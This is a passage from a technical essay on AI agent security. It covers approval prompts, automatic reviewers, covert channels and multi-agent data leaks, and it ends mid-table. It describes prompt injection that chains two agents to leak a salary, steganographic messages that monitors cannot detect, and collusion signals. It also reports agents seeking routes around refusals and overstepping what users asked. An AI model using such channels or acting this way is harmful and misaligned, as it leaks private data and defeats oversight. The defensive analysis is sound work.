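Neugent wanted the system to identify each reviewer and record each release for accountability. Reviewers had to know the subject well enough to recognise what they could release, were not to approve unfamiliar data, and were to own the data where possible. Many agent prompts go to people who don't meet these requirements. A developer can judge a change to their own code but may have no authority over the customer records visible in a screenshot. The log should also keep the exact call the reviewer saw, because "approved" alone doesn't show what the person agreed to.

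### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 account of the automatic reviewer. By August they accepted 97%. These rates are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent on coding tasks. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

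The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers stopped six. They would have stopped about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently, so the testers added less to the automatic reviewer than expected from their own poor score. Anthropic was about to make the automatic reviewer its default. Developers protecting their own work may be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own files at risk.

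Surveys give some reason to doubt that they are much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so warning people may not help much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

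Reviewers who pay attention can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work, ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

People did better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another left approval to a model, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. People approving each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, the model about 54%, and the group with rules about 40%, as calculated from the published counts and differences.

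The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but protection got worse. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. Fewer prompts therefore do not always make people more careful. Still, participants who decided on each action individually stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they had few decisions to make and the actions concerned everyday matters such as money and messages. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

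### The load on one reviewer

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and its user spends 20 seconds on each. That takes

200 × 20 = 4,000 seconds,

or about 67 minutes. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer meets one every five working days, after more than five and a half hours of reading. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, would stop one about every 37 working days, at a cost of some 41 hours per catch. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate would not rescue the process. Even if their errors were independent, both would miss 0.864², or about 75%, of the harmful requests.

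Now suppose that software shows the user only the five riskiest requests each day, including all the harmful ones. The user can spend two minutes on each and finish in 10 minutes, and one in 25 of the requests shown is harmful. Each decision now merits attention, and the user is more likely to give it. But this depends on the software choosing correctly, since the user never sees the requests it lets through. Neugent drew a similar conclusion about guards, warning that risk grows with volume and advising designers not to build a guard that needs a full-time human reviewer.

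### What vendors changed

Vendors have reduced the number of approval prompts in three ways. One is a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach so that it can run without approval. Claude Code has one built in, but Anthropic concedes that users must configure it for each new capability and that network access breaks the isolation.

The second way is to approve safe actions automatically. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files without asking. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes through version control. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with similar rules. Its agents may edit the user's workflow and data directories freely, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because that could change the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting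 any workflow.

In auto mode, a model reviews the remaining actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as a research preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments. In the March tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the filter in the load example missed 17%, one harmful action would get past it unseen about every six weeks.

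Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode, Auto-review.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents sometimes look for another route after a refusal. Claude Code therefore returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, and it checks whether the destination of a code upload is public. This check addresses the kind of transfer seen in the PixelLeak case.

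Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### When approval helps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can understand them.

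Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, consequential and easy to understand. The email to the supplier qualifies because it is short, nobody can take it back, and the officer knows why the second source matters. A message giving a home address to a stranger also qualifies. Companies can keep prompts for such cases even in auto mode, because explicit "ask" and "deny" rules take effect before the automatic reviewer, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help users decide where to spend their time.

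A user asked to approve the 150th obscure command of the day can't tell what it will do and has work to finish, so they click "yes". If the command leaks a client's file, the log records the user's approval, and the vendor or employer can blame them for a decision they had no real way to make. This kind of approval shifts responsibility to the user without reducing the agent's span, so a developer assessing the agent should treat the action as unreviewed.

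## Leaks through timing, choice and accumulation

The purchasing officer can read an email and delete a revealing sentence, but the supplier may also learn something from when the email arrives, which of several acceptable answers the agent chose, or how the email compares with last month's. A list of forbidden words can't catch these leaks, and a person who approves one message at a time will seldom notice them.

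### Storage channels and timing channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to its owner. Blocking forbidden files and messages is not enough because the program could, for example, encode data in the amount of the bill its owner has to receive. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, and another program could read the signal from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and reserved the term "covert channel" for channels not intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

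Official usage of "covert channel" became broader. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, includes *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which applies the term to any channel a program can use to pass information in breach of the security policy. In a storage channel, one program changes something the system stores and another program detects the change. In a timing channel, one program changes how long another has to wait.

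*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a storage channel that depends on an error message. Unix returns an error when a program tries to delete a directory that contains files. A Secret program can put a file in a directory or leave it empty, and an unclassified program that tries to delete the directory receives one bit from whether the attempt fails. Two programs that share a processor can use a timing channel. The Secret program runs at an agreed moment to signal a one and stays idle to signal a zero, and the unclassified program detects whether it has to wait.

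### Noninterference

The Bell-LaPadula rules do not prevent either leak, because they control access to files and say nothing about error messages or delays. Noninterference is a stricter requirement, which Williams credits to Goguen and Meseguer. It says that what High does must not change what Low sees. Let *w* be the whole sequence of inputs to a system that involves no chance, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with High's inputs removed. If low(*w*) is everything Low observes, then for every *w*

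low(*w*) = low(purge(*w*)).

The Unix directory fails this test. If the Secret program's actions are removed from the sequence, the directory stays empty and the deletion succeeds.

Williams also repeats an example from Dorothy Denning, the instruction "if a = 0 then b := c". The value of *c* moves to *b* openly, but anyone who can see whether *b* changed also learns something about *a*. An agent that sends a certain reply only when a medical file mentions cancer leaks that fact in the same way, even if no word of the reply comes from the file. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which does not cover this kind of leak.

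Noninterference is hard to maintain in practice, partly because two components that each satisfy it may violate it together when connected by feedback. It is also too strict for any program meant to release information. An agent that answers customers from their private order records has to behave differently when the records differ, so its developer needs to know how much that behaviour can reveal.

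### How evaluators measured a channel

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information without errors. Gligor presents a method by Jonathan Millen that starts by counting *N*(*t*), the number of different messages a sender could complete in exactly *t* seconds. The capacity in bits per second is

*C* = lim (log₂ *N*(*t*)) / *t* as *t* grows.

Take the Trojan horse that the NRL Pump was designed to frustrate, which delays an acknowledgement by one second for a zero and two seconds for a one. Every message begins with one of these signals, so

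*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 each second, so the channel's capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. The method assumes that no other program disturbs the signal, so the result is a worst case. For Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, the method gave about 0.5 bits per second for the directory channel and 48 bits per second for a channel that worked by filling a shared table of files.

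The Orange Book set three thresholds:

- **Above 100 bits per second** a channel was "high", because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
- **Below 1 bit per second** it was acceptable in most applications.
- **Above 0.1 bits per second** the system should, where possible, be able to record the channel's use for auditors.

The limits were a compromise, since narrowing a channel often slows the computer for everyone. Gligor concedes that no specific policy justified the values of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and shows that the harm from a channel depends on which secret leaks. At 10,000 bits per second, a spy could extract about 18 satellite images an hour from a collection of 10,000, which might be tolerable. But a 64-bit encryption key would leak through a channel of 0.1 bits per second in under 11 minutes.

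Gligor's guide leaves out channels that only administrators can exploit, using trusted software, because administrators could leak secrets more easily in other ways. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can email anyone, so its covert channels matter only once a guard has closed the easier routes. NIST's catalogue of safeguards still includes covert channel analysis, but CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that none of the standard baselines include it, so an organisation that follows only a baseline will not do it.

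### An agent with 16 approved replies

Suppose an agent has read a file containing a 128-bit encryption key. It may write to outsiders only by choosing one of 16 approved replies, such as "Your order is on its way" or "Please call the office". None of them mentions the key, and a reviewer would pass them all. But a hostile instruction in the context could make the choice depend on the key. If the outsider has numbered the replies from 0 to 15, each one carries up to

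log₂ 16 = 4 bits,

and the whole key leaves in 128 / 4 = 32 replies. At one reply a minute the rate is 4/60, or about 0.067 bits per second. That is too slow for the Orange Book to have asked for auditing, yet the key is gone in about half an hour. The attacker need not even wait for the end. After 24 replies only 32 bits are missing, and a computer can try the remaining four billion or so keys.

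Four bits is a maximum. If an agent chooses its reply only to suit the customer, the choice reveals information about the customer's order but not about the key.

Timing can carry more information than the choice of reply. If the agent sends one reply each minute but can choose the second at which to send it, it has 16 × 60 = 960 options, or about 9.9 bits per reply. Free text, such as the remarks on the ship's order, carries far more than either. A single 22-character reference number could contain the whole key.

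The table shows what a developer could do about the 16-reply agent. It assumes that the agent always replies, because silence would be another option.

| Restriction | Bits per reply | Time to leak the key | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at any second of each minute | 9.9 | 13 minutes | Filler when there is nothing to say |
| One reply exactly on the minute | 4 | 32 minutes | Filler, and a wait of up to a minute |
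| Two approved replies, on the minute | 1 | 2 hours 8 minutes | Little more than yes or no |
| 16 approved replies, on the hour | 4 | 32 hours | A wait of up to an hour |
| Reply and time fixed before the agent reads the file | 0 | Never | The reply cannot use anything in the file |

Halving the number of replies on the list reduces what each reply can leak by only one bit. Sending replies more slowly protects a secret only if the secret expires before it leaks. Choosing the reply before reading the file is the only complete remedy in the table, but it removes the reason for reading the file. CaMeL's fixed plans are a partial remedy, because private data can still determine which branch of a plan runs.

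*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes giving each destination a budget of covert bits. When suspicious messages have used up the budget, the guard delays or blocks the next one. The budget refills over time, so a patient attacker can still extract a short secret, as under the Orange Book's limits. A fixed total for each secret would be safer. If the agent had to stop after ten replies, 88 bits of the key would remain unknown, but a person would have to take over the correspondence.

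Random delays also make timing harder to read, though Metere accepts that only sending at a constant rate closes a timing channel completely.

### What language models reveal in experiments

An agent can leak information through its choices even when no one has told it to encode a secret. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested four unmodified agents, each with three models, on a stored copy of part of the web. Some pages contained an extra link to a site the researchers controlled. That site offered several links on different subjects, and the agent followed the one that suited its task. The site's owner saw only which page the agent requested, and used that to offer narrower choices next.

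On 500 questions from public forums, the researchers recovered the concepts in the user's question with an average score of 0.89. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the attacker misses concepts or adds wrong ones. The average excludes the 6% of attempts in which the attacker could not read the agent's path at all.

These agents leaked much less efficiently than a program built to leak. The attacker identified the agent's interest 93.8% of the time with four distinct links, but only 50% of the time with 16. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong links, a choice among four revealed about 1.6 of a possible 2 bits, and a choice among 16 revealed about 1.0 of a possible 4. A list of 16 approved replies would therefore leak its full 4 bits only if something made the agent follow a code.

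Four existing defences hardly helped. FIDES lowered the score only from 0.89 to 0.87, because the agent put no private data into its requests. Liang and colleagues did better by fetching every linked page, whatever the user had asked, and letting the agent choose among the stored copies. This lowered the score to 0.39 but required more than four times as many page fetches. The attacker still saw nearly all the right subjects, but mixed with many wrong ones.

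Someone who can watch the network may learn a user's topic without controlling any website. Liang and colleagues reran three earlier attacks of this type:

- **An attack by Jeong and colleagues** uses the sequence of sites an agent visits. It scored 0.73 on single questions and 0.08 on longer conversations, on a coarser scale that counts only groups of topics.
- **AgentPrint** looks at patterns in encrypted traffic between the user and the agent. It named the right category for 43% of the questions and 16% of the conversations.
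- **SkillWatermark** was right about two-thirds of the time on both, but only after someone had planted instructions in the agent's skills to produce recognisable traffic.

The first two needed no change to the agent. All these results come from experiments. The researchers had to adapt the older attacks to their own test system, which may have weakened the attacks.

Ordinary-looking text can also hide information. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) showed in an experiment with a small model that messages could do their job almost perfectly while carrying one bit of private data. They used a procedure around the model, without training or instructing the model to hide anything. They also proved that a monitor that sees the messages but not the private data behind them generally can't rule out such a leak.

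A guard can remove invisible characters from a message without harming it, but removing information carried by the choice of words requires rewriting the text. Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with a fixed form giving only the decision the recipient needed. Each message then carried at most 0.028 bits about the private fact. The recipient made the same decisions as before, but this worked because the task had only 16 possible answers.

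### Harmless items that reveal something together

Officials may be willing to declassify any single satellite photograph but not the whole collection, because the collection would show what the satellites can see and which places interest the government. Security specialists call this problem aggregation. A related problem, inference, arises when someone works out a secret from facts that are not secret.

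Suppose the payroll assistant may tell a manager the total salary of a team but not what any one person earns. In July it reports a total of £250,000 for the team's five members. Priya leaves, and in August it reports £205,000 for the other four. Nobody else's pay has changed, so the manager can work out that Priya earned £45,000. Both answers followed the rule, and a minimum group size of four would not have prevented the leak.

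The assistant could refuse to give the August total after giving the July one. To do this, it needs a record of its earlier answers, including those to other managers who might share them. The refusal is harmless if it depends only on who is in each group, but if it also depends on the amounts, the manager can learn something from it.

Labels do not prevent leaks through accumulation, because the join of several Internal labels is still Internal. Suppose an agent reads a director's travel bookings, a list of visitors and a lawyer's timesheet, all open to staff, and concludes that the company is about to buy a competitor. The conclusion should be Restricted, but the software will label it Internal and let the agent post it in the company chat. Someone could give the combination a higher label in advance, as the designers of the Secure Military Message System did for containers, but they would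 have to foresee that these three records together reveal the purchase.

People with access to all three records could always draw this conclusion, but few had the time or a reason to look. An agent may read the records together for an unrelated task and mention the purchase in its summary as helpful background. In the payroll case, a manager who asks why costs fell may be told Priya's salary as the explanation without having tried to find it.

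Outsiders can also use a language model's skill at inference. Liang and colleagues used a model to guess a user's question from the links an agent chose. In a test on one agent, the guesses scored 0.81, compared with 0.13 when the model had only the general subject area.

### Cover stories and refusals

The measures that protect a secret can also reveal it. Suppose a Secret user has created a file called "agents", and an unclassified user tries to create one with the same name. If the system refuses, the unclassified user learns that the Secret file exists. If the system allows it, two files will have the same name. Keeping separate versions of the same item at different levels is called polyinstantiation, and is particularly awkward in databases.

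For example, a ship may be carrying missiles to a secret destination. If the unclassified record shows an empty ship, a clerk may assign it another cargo. The American practice is to enter a cover story, such as engine parts for Cyprus, in the unclassified record. The clerk no longer thinks the ship is empty, but may try to add a container for Cyprus. The British practice is to show the word "classified" instead. This is simpler and involves no false data, but the clerk learns that something is being hidden, and people end up needing high clearances to do ordinary work.

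An agent that has both versions in its context has to track which one each person may hear, and one mistake can reveal both the secret and the lie. It is safer for the database to select the version before the agent reads anything, so that an agent working for the clerk sees only the engine parts. But the agent may then save the false cargo in its notes or pass it to other agents, which will base their plans on it.

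Refusals can leak information outside the military as well. Suppose someone asks the law firm's agent whether the firm would sue company A for them. If the agent replies that it can't help because of a conflict of interest, it has revealed that A is probably a client. An outsider could ask about one company after another and find out which ones the firm represents. A receptionist would probably become suspicious after the third call, but an agent that starts each conversation with a fresh context has no record of the earlier ones. The firm could instead have the agent answer every such enquiry with "a lawyer will contact you", after the same delay each time. This hides the client list, but lawyers then have to handle enquiries that the agent could have settled.

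### Memory across sessions

Lampson's first condition for confining a program was that it keep nothing between calls. Otherwise, it could store a customer's data and return the data the next time the program's owner called it. Agents with long-term memory violate this condition because they are designed to keep information between calls.

Memory also weakens per-session limits on leaks. Suppose the agent that chooses each reply from 16 options gets a fresh context after every eight replies, so each session can leak at most 32 bits. Without notes or an outside hint, the agent doesn't know which part of the key it has already sent. If it can record how much it has sent, it finishes sending the key in four sessions.

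The outsider can store information from each visit even if the agent doesn't. Liang and colleagues' site stored what it learned on each visit and combined the results over conversations with 26 test personas. It recovered facts such as location and employment status with an average score of 0.80, though for three of the four agents, some conversations revealed nothing.

To catch such accumulation, a guard would have to record what each outsider had already received, across sessions and from all the company's agents. It would need that record to stop the August payroll total or the last few replies that leak the key. The record would itself aggregate everything the company had released and note what each item might reveal, so it would need a label at least as high as those of the secrets it protected.

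## What happens when approved systems are joined

A single agent can leak a secret piece by piece, as happened with the encryption key. Several joined systems can also leak a secret by passing it from one level to the next, even if each system moves it no further than it is approved to.

### The cascade problem

Suppose one computer has approval to hold data from Unclassified to Secret, and another from Secret to Top Secret. American officials called such a set of levels an accreditation range, meaning the levels they trusted a system to keep apart and label correctly. Approval meant that officials accepted the risk of a leak across that range. Someone then links the two computers to exchange only Secret files, which both may hold. The network now has a path from Top Secret to Unclassified, but nobody approved a system for that range.

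In *The Cascading Problem*, Millen (1991) explains how an attacker could use such a path. Hostile software in the higher system relabels a Top Secret file as Secret. The file crosses the link legitimately, and hostile software in the lower system relabels it again. The attack would fail if either system were perfect.

Breaking two systems may be harder for an attacker than breaking one. Millen cites Lee's argument that two systems of the American grade B2 in a row would resist attack about as well as one of the next grade, B3, if their flaws were independent. But Lee added that independence is hard to demonstrate. Two computers with the same operating system share its flaws, and viruses had already shown that an attacker does not need physical access to both. Millen therefore assumes the worst case, in which a path is no stronger than the strongest system the attacker must defeat.

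A quick test for a cascade problem compares the ranges of every pair of systems. If the levels form a single order, without categories, there is no problem as long as each pair of ranges either shares no level or has one range inside the other. The two computers fail this test because their ranges share only Secret and neither range contains the other. The test can also flag systems that have no cascade problem, because it ignores whether they are connected.

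Officials cannot check a network once and then treat it as a single approved system. In Millen's example, system A covers Secret to Top Secret, and system B covers Confidential to Top Secret. Joining them is safe, since B is strong enough for the whole range. B is then connected to a third system that covers Confidential to Secret. Without defeating B, an attacker can now lower a Top Secret file to Secret in A, pass it through B at that level, and lower it to Confidential in the third system.

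### Secure parts in an insecure whole

The cascade problem arises because approved systems may fail. Connecting systems can also cause a leak when every part works perfectly. Consider an encryption device with two secret input bits, *H*₁ and *H*₂. It generates a random bit *R* and publishes

*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It also sends *R* to a secret output, for whoever has to decrypt the message. *R* is a one-time pad, a random key that the device never reuses, so *L* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are. Now someone connects the secret output back to the second secret input. This looks harmless, because it joins one secret wire to another. But *H*₂ is now equal to *R*, so

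*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*₁,

and the device publishes its secret unencrypted.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which ways of connecting systems preserve several security properties of this kind. The properties generally hold when two systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the other, but not when there is feedback, in which output returns to a system that helped produce it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, the rule that High's actions must not change what Low sees. They also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

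These theorems assume that every part has the property in full, so they do not cover a chain of systems that may each fail. Agents in a conversation also have feedback, because each reply becomes input to the next. McLean found that a stricter property, separability, still holds when systems are connected with feedback. It requires that anything High might do is compatible with anything Low might do, as if the two ran on separate machines. An agent that reads private records to answer a customer cannot meet that requirement.

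Tools that track labels through programs usually enforce a weaker condition, which ignores what an observer can learn when a program stops making progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld list a version of LIO, the library behind ELBA's floating labels, among these tools. They show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that programs meeting this condition can be insecure when they run together. Suppose one program sends "yes" but hangs if the secret answer is no, and another sends "no" but hangs if it is yes. Each leaks only by hanging, which the condition ignores. A third program that forwards whichever message arrives publishes the answer.

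*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents. It constructs numbered agents that are each safe on every input when run alone, but a pair of them requests a dangerous program exactly when their numbers match. Testing each agent alone cannot find the danger, because the danger depends on the message between them. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. The paper also treats a group of agents as one bigger agent, so an examiner can analyse the group like a single agent.

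### Two agents and a message board

Suppose the company with Public, Internal and Restricted data has two agents. Agent 1 reads internal documents and fetches web pages. Agent 2 reads and updates payroll records. Both read and post on an internal message board that staff trust.

| | Secrecy: highest read → lowest written | Integrity: least reliable read → most reliable written |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Internal → Public (one level) | Anyone → Staff (one level) |
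| Agent 2 | Restricted → Internal (one level) | Staff → Payroll office (one level) |
| The pair | Restricted → Public (two levels) | Anyone → Payroll office (two levels) |

The secrecy path exists because agent 2 may write to the board and agent 1 may read it:

view-max(1) ≥ λ(board) ≥ alter-min(2).

The pair can therefore carry information from agent 2's view-max down to agent 1's alter-min. Spans do not always add up in this way. If agent 2 had the same access as agent 1, the pair's secrecy span would still be one level.

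To use the path, an attacker puts text on a web page that leads agent 1 to post, "Finance needs Priya's salary today." Agent 2 treats this as a colleague's request and replies with the figure. Agent 1 reads the reply and puts the figure into a web address. Each agent stays within its approved range.

The old cascade required hostile software in both computers. Here a single web page can steer both agents, and the board delivers the attacker's request to agent 2. If the agents run the same model, wording that works on one may well work on the other, so Lee's argument that their flaws are independent is weak.

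A map of the approved connections may also be incomplete. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had communicated through a service meant for downloading software packages.

### Memory, credentials and outside servers

Anything that one agent writes and another reads can pass information between them, as the board did. If agent 2 saves a salary in a shared memory, agent 1 may find it there weeks later, when neither has the original conversation in its context.

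Credentials can join domains even when no message contains private data. If a coordinating agent lends its payroll token to an agent that browses the web, the browsing agent's view-max rises to Restricted while its alter-min stays at Public. An agent can also benefit from a credential it never holds by persuading the agent that holds it to use it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a team of a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. It reports that authorization checks built into the system's structure could contain a compromised agent even after a model's judgement had failed. Adding an observer reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7% without weakening those checks.

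A tool server run by another company is a connection too. Each request sends data to the server's operator, and each result brings in text that the operator could have changed. If both agents use the same outside note-taking service, that service may connect them even though the company that deployed them never did.

### Agents of different organisations

Inside one company, somebody can at least map the whole network. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) examine agents whose owners have no common authority, and state whether earlier work had provided evidence of each challenge.

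| Challenge | Example or concern | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted dynamic grouping | A temporary team includes a model with a hidden backdoor | None |
| Collusion control | Two agents signal by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 | Partial |
| Conflicting incentives and goals | A drug company's agent steers a hospital towards its products | None |
| Distributed self-tuning misalignment | One firm's corrupted training data affects another through shared updates | None |
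| Provenance obscurity | No single log shows where a false revenue figure came from | None |
| Context bypass | Two permitted answers together reveal a salary | None |
| Confidentiality and integrity | A patient alters a prescription that encryption hid from the agents that wrote it | Partial |

The partial evidence on collusion comes from Motwani and colleagues' work on agents that hide messages in ordinary text, which does not cover settings where nobody can observe all the agents. For confidentiality and integrity, Ko and colleagues cite work on privacy-preserving services that does not extend to chains of several organisations. The other five challenges rested on plausible scenarios rather than experiments.

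Context bypass can occur without hostile software. For example, a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its personnel agent who the department's highest-paid member is. Neither agent has the other's answer, but together the two answers reveal that person's salary. Ko and colleagues propose a firewall model that reads the whole conversation rather than one message at a time. A company could cover both of its agents this way, but if the agents belonged to different companies, each firewall would check only its own company's answer, which is harmless by itself.

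### How far data and injected text spread

Researchers began measuring these flows in 2026, mostly in simulations or in systems with a single owner. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from medicine, finance, law and business. In one workflow, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but it had sent another agent the patient's complete medical record.

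| Where they looked | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a team | 27.2% |
| Messages within the team | 68.8% |
| The team's shared memory | 46.7% |

Dividing the work among agents made the final output safer, but about 42% of the team runs leaked only internally, where checking the output would not reveal the leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any sensitive item the task did not require as a leak, even if it stayed inside the system, so these figures measure exposure, not theft. They tested models of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

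*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) studied leaks in which nobody had compromised an agent or planted a malicious prompt. With the same layout of agents, leakage varied by a factor of roughly 100 depending on the framework, the software that runs the agents and passes their messages. A company therefore needs more than a diagram of the agents' connections to judge how much they might leak.

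Injected text can also travel between assistants that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who exchanged ordinary files and each had an assistant with a private memory. In larger simulations, text from one poisoned file reached 60–80% of the assistants running one version of GPT-5.6, through chains of up to eight. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, and an outside server helped to keep the text intact. Without the server's help, the text degraded as assistants summarised it. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block access to the server.

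*Mind Viruses* (2026) measures how well an idea spreads from one agent to the next. An agent counts as infected only if its saved files contain both the idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. In one example, the infection rate at the third step was about 16%. If each meeting carried that chance of infection, an infected agent would have to meet at least seven others to infect more than one on average. An agent that works with two colleagues is therefore much less dangerous than one that posts to a whole company.

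*SoK* (2026), which sorts attacks on groups of agents into eight recurring paths, warns that a failure in a group does not prove that the group caused it, because one of the agents might have failed in the same way alone. AgentLeak's single-agent runs allow group and solo results to be compared for final outputs, but not for internal messages, because a lone agent has none.

### Checking and cutting the connections

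A developer can compute the span of the connected whole with an algorithm that Millen gives for networks. Each point in the calculation is one level on one system. Moving up a level or across a link costs the attacker nothing, while moving down costs the strength of the system where it happens. The cost of a path is the largest cost along it. For points *i* and *j*, the algorithm starts with the cost *P*ᵢⱼ of any direct step and tries every other point *k* as a stopping place:

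*P*ᵢⱼ ← min(*P*ᵢⱼ, max(*P*ᵢₖ, *P*ₖⱼ)).

There is a cascade problem if the weakest path has less strength than the drop between its ends requires. In the message board example, each agent has approval for a drop of one level, so the path's strength is max(1, 0, 1) = 1, while the full drop requires 2. Making either agent strong enough for a two-level drop would solve the problem. Ten agents with three levels each have 30 points, and the calculation takes about 30³ = 27,000 steps, so a company could repeat it whenever someone adds a tool. Assigning an agent a strength is harder, because its resistance to attack varies with the task and the attacker. A cautious developer would assume that every agent can fail and would look only at the span.

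One-way links remove some paths. The US government's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* allowed a lower system to send data to a higher one if no acknowledgement came back. If agent 1 could post on the board but not read it, salaries could no longer reach the web, but a stranger's text could still reach the payroll records. If agent 1 could only read the board, that text could not reach the records, but salaries could still reach the web. Blocking both paths would mean giving up the shared board.

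Companies may also want some information to come back. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pilot platform for financial institutions that lets files from personal workspaces enter the organisation's controlled space after approval. The organisation's documents normally stay there, but status summaries may return. The link added less than 0.2% to the running time. The summaries still carry information to a less controlled place, so they need the same checks as any other release.

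Labels can keep a shared board usable. If the board's software gave each post the label of its author's context, agent 2's reply would be Restricted and agent 1 could not read it. *SafeFlow* carries such labels from one agent to the next when work is handed over. It also evaluates the workflow as a whole, because a harmful goal can look harmless once agents split it into subtasks. The approach works only if every agent's software preserves the labels, and it brings back label creep.

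None of these remedies works fully when a company cannot inspect the other agent. The company cannot see which model a supplier's agent uses, what data it retains or which other agents it communicates with, and it cannot make the supplier's software handle data according to its label. American military rules quoted in the guideline let untrusted and unaccredited systems join a network but allowed them to exchange only non-sensitive unclassified information. The equivalent for a supplier's agent would be to send it only Public data and treat its messages as text that anyone could have written.

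That would rule out most business, since even an order for spare parts is rarely public. For systems under different authorities, the guideline required a written agreement on what they could exchange, how each side's labels corresponded and what safeguards applied. The company can also control its own side of the conversation. Xi summarises a design called Firewalls, which converts incoming messages into a form suited to the task and replaces private details in outgoing ones with less precise information. This limits what the supplier receives, but does not control what its agent does with it. The supplier may also connect its agent to new systems after signing the agreement, which would make the company's calculation of the span wrong without anyone at the company knowing.

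## How such systems were certified, and what could be certified in an agent

Millen's calculation requires a strength for every system on the network, and American officials took those strengths from published ratings. In 1981 the Defense Department opened a centre to evaluate commercial computers. The centre published its criteria in an orange cover in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) later made this Orange Book mandatory for its own technical evaluations. Buyers could learn from a rating which protections a product had and how much evidence supported them.

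### The classes from C1 to A1

In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who became the centre's chief scientist in 1982, recalls a dispute over how to structure the ratings. One proposal was to let each developer pick requirements from a menu to suit the application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, objected that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but not how to compare competing technical ideas. He wanted a single ordered scale, and the group agreed. The group modelled the labels on bond ratings and, in its 1982 draft, named real or planned systems as examples.

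| Class | Main addition to the class below | Example in the draft |
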